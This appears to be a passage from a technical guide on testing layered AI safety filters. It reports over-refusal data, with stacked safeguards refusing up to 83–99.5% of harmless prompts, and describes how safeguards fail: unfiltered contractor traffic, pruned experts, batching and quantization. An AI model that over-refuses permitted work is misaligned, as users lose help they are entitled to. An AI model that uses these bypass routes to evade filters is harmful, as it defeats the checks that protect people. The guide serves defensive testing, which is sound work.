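Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 as successors to Fable 5. Fable 5.2 arrived in November 2026 and keeps the same basic arrangement. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, it is generally available with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model.

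Anthropic now documents classifier refusals for Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the small Haiku 5.5, as well as for the Fable models. It sets the safeguards separately for each model and subject, according to what the model can do. The figures from June and August therefore describe Fable 5 and may not hold for Fable 5.2. A developer who moves to the newer model should measure the flag rate again, even if the application sends the same requests.

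### Traffic that never reached the filter

A threshold has no effect on traffic that bypasses the filter. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed such a case in its *Risk Report* (2026), the one that led to the review of contractor transcripts described in the previous section. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025, when it first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives the same figures and describes the period as almost a year.

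The contractors were in effect trusted users, but the checks on them were weak. Outside vendors had vetted them, and according to the report, as quoted by The Next Web, many vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic also thought a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer, someone paid to attack the model to find its weaknesses.

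Even a small gap like this can make a filter much less effective. If a filter catches 95% of harmful requests but 2% of traffic bypasses it, the system catches about 93%, assuming harmful requests are spread evenly across traffic. But an attacker who finds the gap will send every request through it, and the filter will catch none of them. Mowshowitz therefore suggests that when people claim to have beaten the classifiers, there is a good chance they bypassed them without finding a jailbreak. Anthropic's main worry was that other such gaps might exist.

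An operator can look for such gaps by comparing flag counts with traffic on each route into the model. Anthropic's production filter flagged about 0.05% of ordinary traffic in the trial that Cunningham and colleagues describe. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would produce about 66,500 flags, and contractors hired to attack the model should have produced more. A route with that much traffic and no recorded flags almost certainly has a broken filter or a broken log.

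## Testing the assembled system

A model, a steering method and two filters can each pass their own tests and still make an unsafe product together. They may fail on the same requests, and the software that runs the model can change replies that were safe in testing. Operators therefore need to test the whole system as users get it.

### When two filters miss the same cases

As with Anthropic's probe and classifier, the value of a second filter depends on overlap: two filters that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they miss the same ones. Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. For miss rates p₁ and p₂ whose errors have correlation ρ, the joint miss rate is

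p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

With both rates at 10%, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of only 0.3 raises the joint rate from 1% to 3.7%.

When filters wrongly flag harmless requests, it helps if their errors overlap. Two filters that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless requests will together flag 9.75% if their errors are independent, but only 5% if they flag the same ones. The ideal pair would miss different attacks and raise the same false alarms, but an operator can't assume that two filters will do this just because they work differently.

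### A stack of seven safeguards

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured this overlap for seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an old model with weak safety training. The safeguards were two filters that look for unusual text, two activation probes, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that answers several altered copies of a request and takes a majority vote. An automated attack tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests in three independent runs.

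The researchers measured overlap in three ways:

- They attacked each safeguard separately and compared which of the 100 requests got through. The successful prompts could differ between safeguards.
- They sent the same attack prompts to every safeguard, which is the situation the formula describes.
- They attacked the whole stack, which is what a real attacker would face.

In the separate attacks, the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. No pair clearly exceeded the baseline of 0.62, which was the average correlation between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, so any two safeguards will tend to fail on the same ones. The experiment therefore does not show that similarities between the safeguards caused their failures to overlap.

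Several safeguards blocked almost none of the 800 shared attack prompts. The two text filters blocked 0 and 7, and the two probes blocked 0 and 30, while the guard model blocked 786. Two filters that block nothing have perfectly correlated failures, because both let through whatever the model answers. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend also scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts. This comparison is also useful when a filter blocks many prompts. On Llama 2 7B, one probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but hardly reduced the number of harmful answers, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

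The next table shows how often attacks on Vicuna succeeded. Without safeguards, 74% succeeded. The prediction counts the requests that got through every safeguard in the separate attacks.

| Stack | Best safeguard alone | Predicted for the stack | Measured for the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |

If the failures had been independent, the combined success rate would have been 14%, the product of the six separate rates. The researchers also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

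The guard model supplied nearly all the protection in the full stack, but how well it worked depended on the attack. Against a second kind of attack, it let through 19% instead of 3%, even though that attack tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. The full stack's 2% rate may therefore not hold against other attackers. Both target models are small and date from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to current products. The gap between predicted and measured results is still a good reason to test the assembled system by attacking it.

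### Over-refusal in the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also counted how often harmless prompts went unanswered, whether because of a filter or the model itself. They used 100 harmless counterparts of the harmful requests and 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal.

| Safeguards | 100 matched prompts | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
| Either text filter | 8% | 16% |
| Early-layer probe | 15% | 17% |
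| Vote over altered copies | 20% | 31% |
| Middle-layer probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Prompt that encourages refusal | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, predicted | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, measured | 83% | 99.5% |

Refusal rates for single safeguards ranged from 8% to 39% on the matched prompts, and the 8% came entirely from the model's own refusals. The prediction of 60% counts every prompt that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone. The assembled stack refused all of those and 23 more prompts. Two of the safeguards change how the model answers, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. For example, the prompt that encourages refusal also affects the answers to the altered copies, and those answers decide the vote.

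With the guard model alone, 3% of attacks succeeded and the system refused 26% of the matched harmless prompts. Adding the other six safeguards lowered the attack success rate to 2%, a difference that could be chance, and raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts to 83%. Both sets of harmless prompts are meant to provoke mistaken refusals, so ordinary users would probably see fewer. Even so, few operators would accept such an increase in refusals for a one-point drop in attack success.

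An operator can check whether a layer is worth keeping by comparing results with and without it. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports this comparison for a system in which a filter called Jev checked every request and, in uncertain cases, the reply as well. The reply check lowered the share of harmful prompts that were answered from 6.5% to 5.6%, but raised the share of harmless prompts that went unanswered from 1.6% to 4.0%. It read only the reply, which may explain some of its mistakes, such as blocking harmless answers about judo and about a violent scene for a television show.

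### Batching

Servers usually process several users' requests together. This batching is one reason greedy decoding does not always give the same reply to the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed saw 6.3% of greedy replies change when they reran the same prompts.

Most of these changes only affect wording. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, an ICML workshop paper, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether batching also changes refusals. With three small models, automated scoring found a changed verdict in 0.51% of safety cases, compared with 0.14% of knowledge and reasoning questions. A reviewer then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be genuine. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as misreading a reworded refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, though it depends on one person's judgement.

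Automated scoring of 15 models found that batching changed the safety verdict in 0% to 2.39% of cases, depending on the model. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81, so batching did not consistently make models less safe. The models whose replies changed most also tended to have the most changed verdicts. Developers can therefore use changes in the text of replies as a warning sign, which they can measure without a safety judge.

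Kadadekar then reran 55 cases in which the score had changed. With the standard settings of the serving program vLLM, 22 scores changed again. With its batch-invariant setting, which keeps the arithmetic the same for every batch size, none changed. The generated texts were also identical, so this result doesn't depend on the scorer. The test covered only three small models on one type of processor, so larger systems need to be tested separately.

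### Running fewer experts

Reducing the number of active experts can have a much larger effect. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain dozens of small subnetworks, or "experts", and a router sends each token to a few of them. Operators can speed up such a model by using fewer experts per token than in training, which takes one line of configuration in vLLM.

*SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, November 2026) kept about two thirds of the usual experts, and text generation became 15% to 28% faster with eight requests in a batch. The paper then tested seven models on 472 harmful requests, with a published jailbreak added, and measured how often each model complied.

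| Model | All experts | Change with fewer experts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite 1.5 | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | 86.9% | −5.3 |

The changes for Ling-lite and GPT-OSS could be due to chance. Human reviewers who counted only clearly harmful replies found a rise of 13.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, instead of 18.4, and a rise of 2.5 points for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which could also be due to chance.

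Other common tests would not have revealed the problem. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than two points on the three models that became less safe. Without the jailbreak, Qwen1.5-MoE's overall compliance did not change. It also refused fewer harmless prompts (18.8% instead of 24.0%), which would look like an improvement to an operator who tested only for over-refusal.

Most of the change arose while the model was reading the prompt and writing its first few tokens. The researchers' remedy, SafeStart, uses all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, and fewer after that. On the three affected models, SafeStart brought compliance to within 1.3 points of the original rate and kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed at batch sizes of 8 and 32. It is weaker when the attack dictates how the reply begins. In one such test on Ling-lite,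 compliance rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 with fewer experts throughout.

### What zero failures can show

Suppose a test of 300 independent trials produces no harmful reply. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

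If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The trials must be independent, so ten replies to each of 30 prompts may not count as 300 trials. If all ten replies to a prompt always have the same result, the test has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound is 9.5%. The bound also applies only to the settings tested. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which sampling produced no harmful replies at one temperature and four at another.

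A test with no failures is much better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a tester initially considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, 520 trials without a failure should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%. For a rare but catastrophic failure, Kaur recommends using attacks that succeed often on an unsafe system and seldom on a safe one, since more ordinary prompts add little evidence.

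A bound of this kind applies only to prompts like those in the test. Attackers choose their prompts, so 300 clean trials with prompts from a public collection don't show that a determined attacker would fail 99% of the time.

### Errors by automated judges

Large tests usually rely on an automated judge to decide which replies are harmful. The simplest judges search for refusal phrases such as "I can't help". In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compressed the key–value cache of Qwen 2.5 3B by discarding most of its entries. The refusal rate fell from 98% to 80.5% according to a keyword check, but was 99% before compression and 99.5% after according to a trained classifier. The two judges disagreed on 56 replies, and a human reviewer agreed with the classifier on 53 of them. The model was still refusing, but without the stock phrases. Xu and colleagues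 found that storing the cache at low precision can actually remove refusals, so an operator who sees a drop in a keyword check needs a better judge to tell whether it is real.

Trained judges can also be unreliable, especially on the odd text that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges' labels with human labels for replies to attacks. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did little better than guessing. Another judge had already flagged every reply as harmful, so these cases were unusually hard, and accuracy on ordinary traffic should be higher. But human reviewers considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong label.

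Even an accurate judge can distort a low failure rate. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the safe ones. It will flag 2.88% of all replies (0.9% + 1.98%), almost three times the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

true rate = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

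In the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.1 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is correct.

The tester has to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled replies. If the tester put the false positive rate at 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected figure would be 0.43%, less than half the true rate. Lee and colleagues therefore give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the test results. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises reporting the number of human-labelled examples and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers.

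When harm is rare, it is often simpler for people to read every flagged reply and a random sample of the rest. The sample matters because a judge can miss failures. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful replies, zero flags in 300 trials gives an upper bound of about 1.25% on the rate of harmful replies, even if the judge never flags a safe one.

### A test procedure

1. Fix the exact production configuration. Besides the sampling settings, this includes the filters and their thresholds, the fallback models, the response to a filter timeout, the batch settings and the number of active experts. Run the test through the same interface that users have.

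2. Test harmful prompts alongside harmless ones on similar subjects, and use more than one kind of attack. Include subtle cases, because obvious ones can make a filter look better than it is. With Jev's input filter in place, only 0.4% of AdvBench's harmful prompts got an answer, compared with 7.5% of those from XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts resemble each other. Include harmless requests from the application's own traffic too. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe to flag 1% of general instructions, but it flagged 26% of their matched harmless prompts.

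3. Sample each prompt several times at the production temperature, since refusals vary with the random draw. Run the unchanged system more than once as well, to learn how much results vary by themselves. Between repeat runs in the SafeStart study, the compliance rate shifted by up to 2.75 points.

4. Score what the user receives. Cognetti and Krishnamachari recorded whether the system blocked each request at the input, the model refused it, the system blocked the reply, or the user got an answer. Adding the input filter cut answers to harmful prompts from 73.2% to 2.4%, but the share of harmless prompts without an answer rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. A service that streams text or uses fallbacks should also record partial replies and which model answered. People should check a sample of the answers, because not every answer to a harmful prompt is harmful. In a sample of 40 from the unfiltered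 model, 6 were safe.

5. Report the counts with confidence intervals, separately for harmful and harmless prompts and for each subject. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, 39 refusals of 100 harmless prompts gave a 95% interval of 30% to 49%, which is too wide for comparing two similar systems.

6. Check every traffic route, including older interfaces, internal tools and contractors' platforms. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic is an example of what a test of the main route would miss. On each route, send a test request that the filter should flag, and confirm that the filter acts and that the log records it.

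7. Retest after any change to the model, prompts, filters or serving software, using the same prompts so that each result has a direct comparison. A quality test is no substitute. Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) examined 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit formats. Prasad and Pal found that most of their models kept their refusals at 4 bits, so an operator can't rely on results for another model or format. Retesting need not take long. By Potraghloo and colleagues' estimate, a refusal test with 1,416 requests takes minutes on a single graphics processor.
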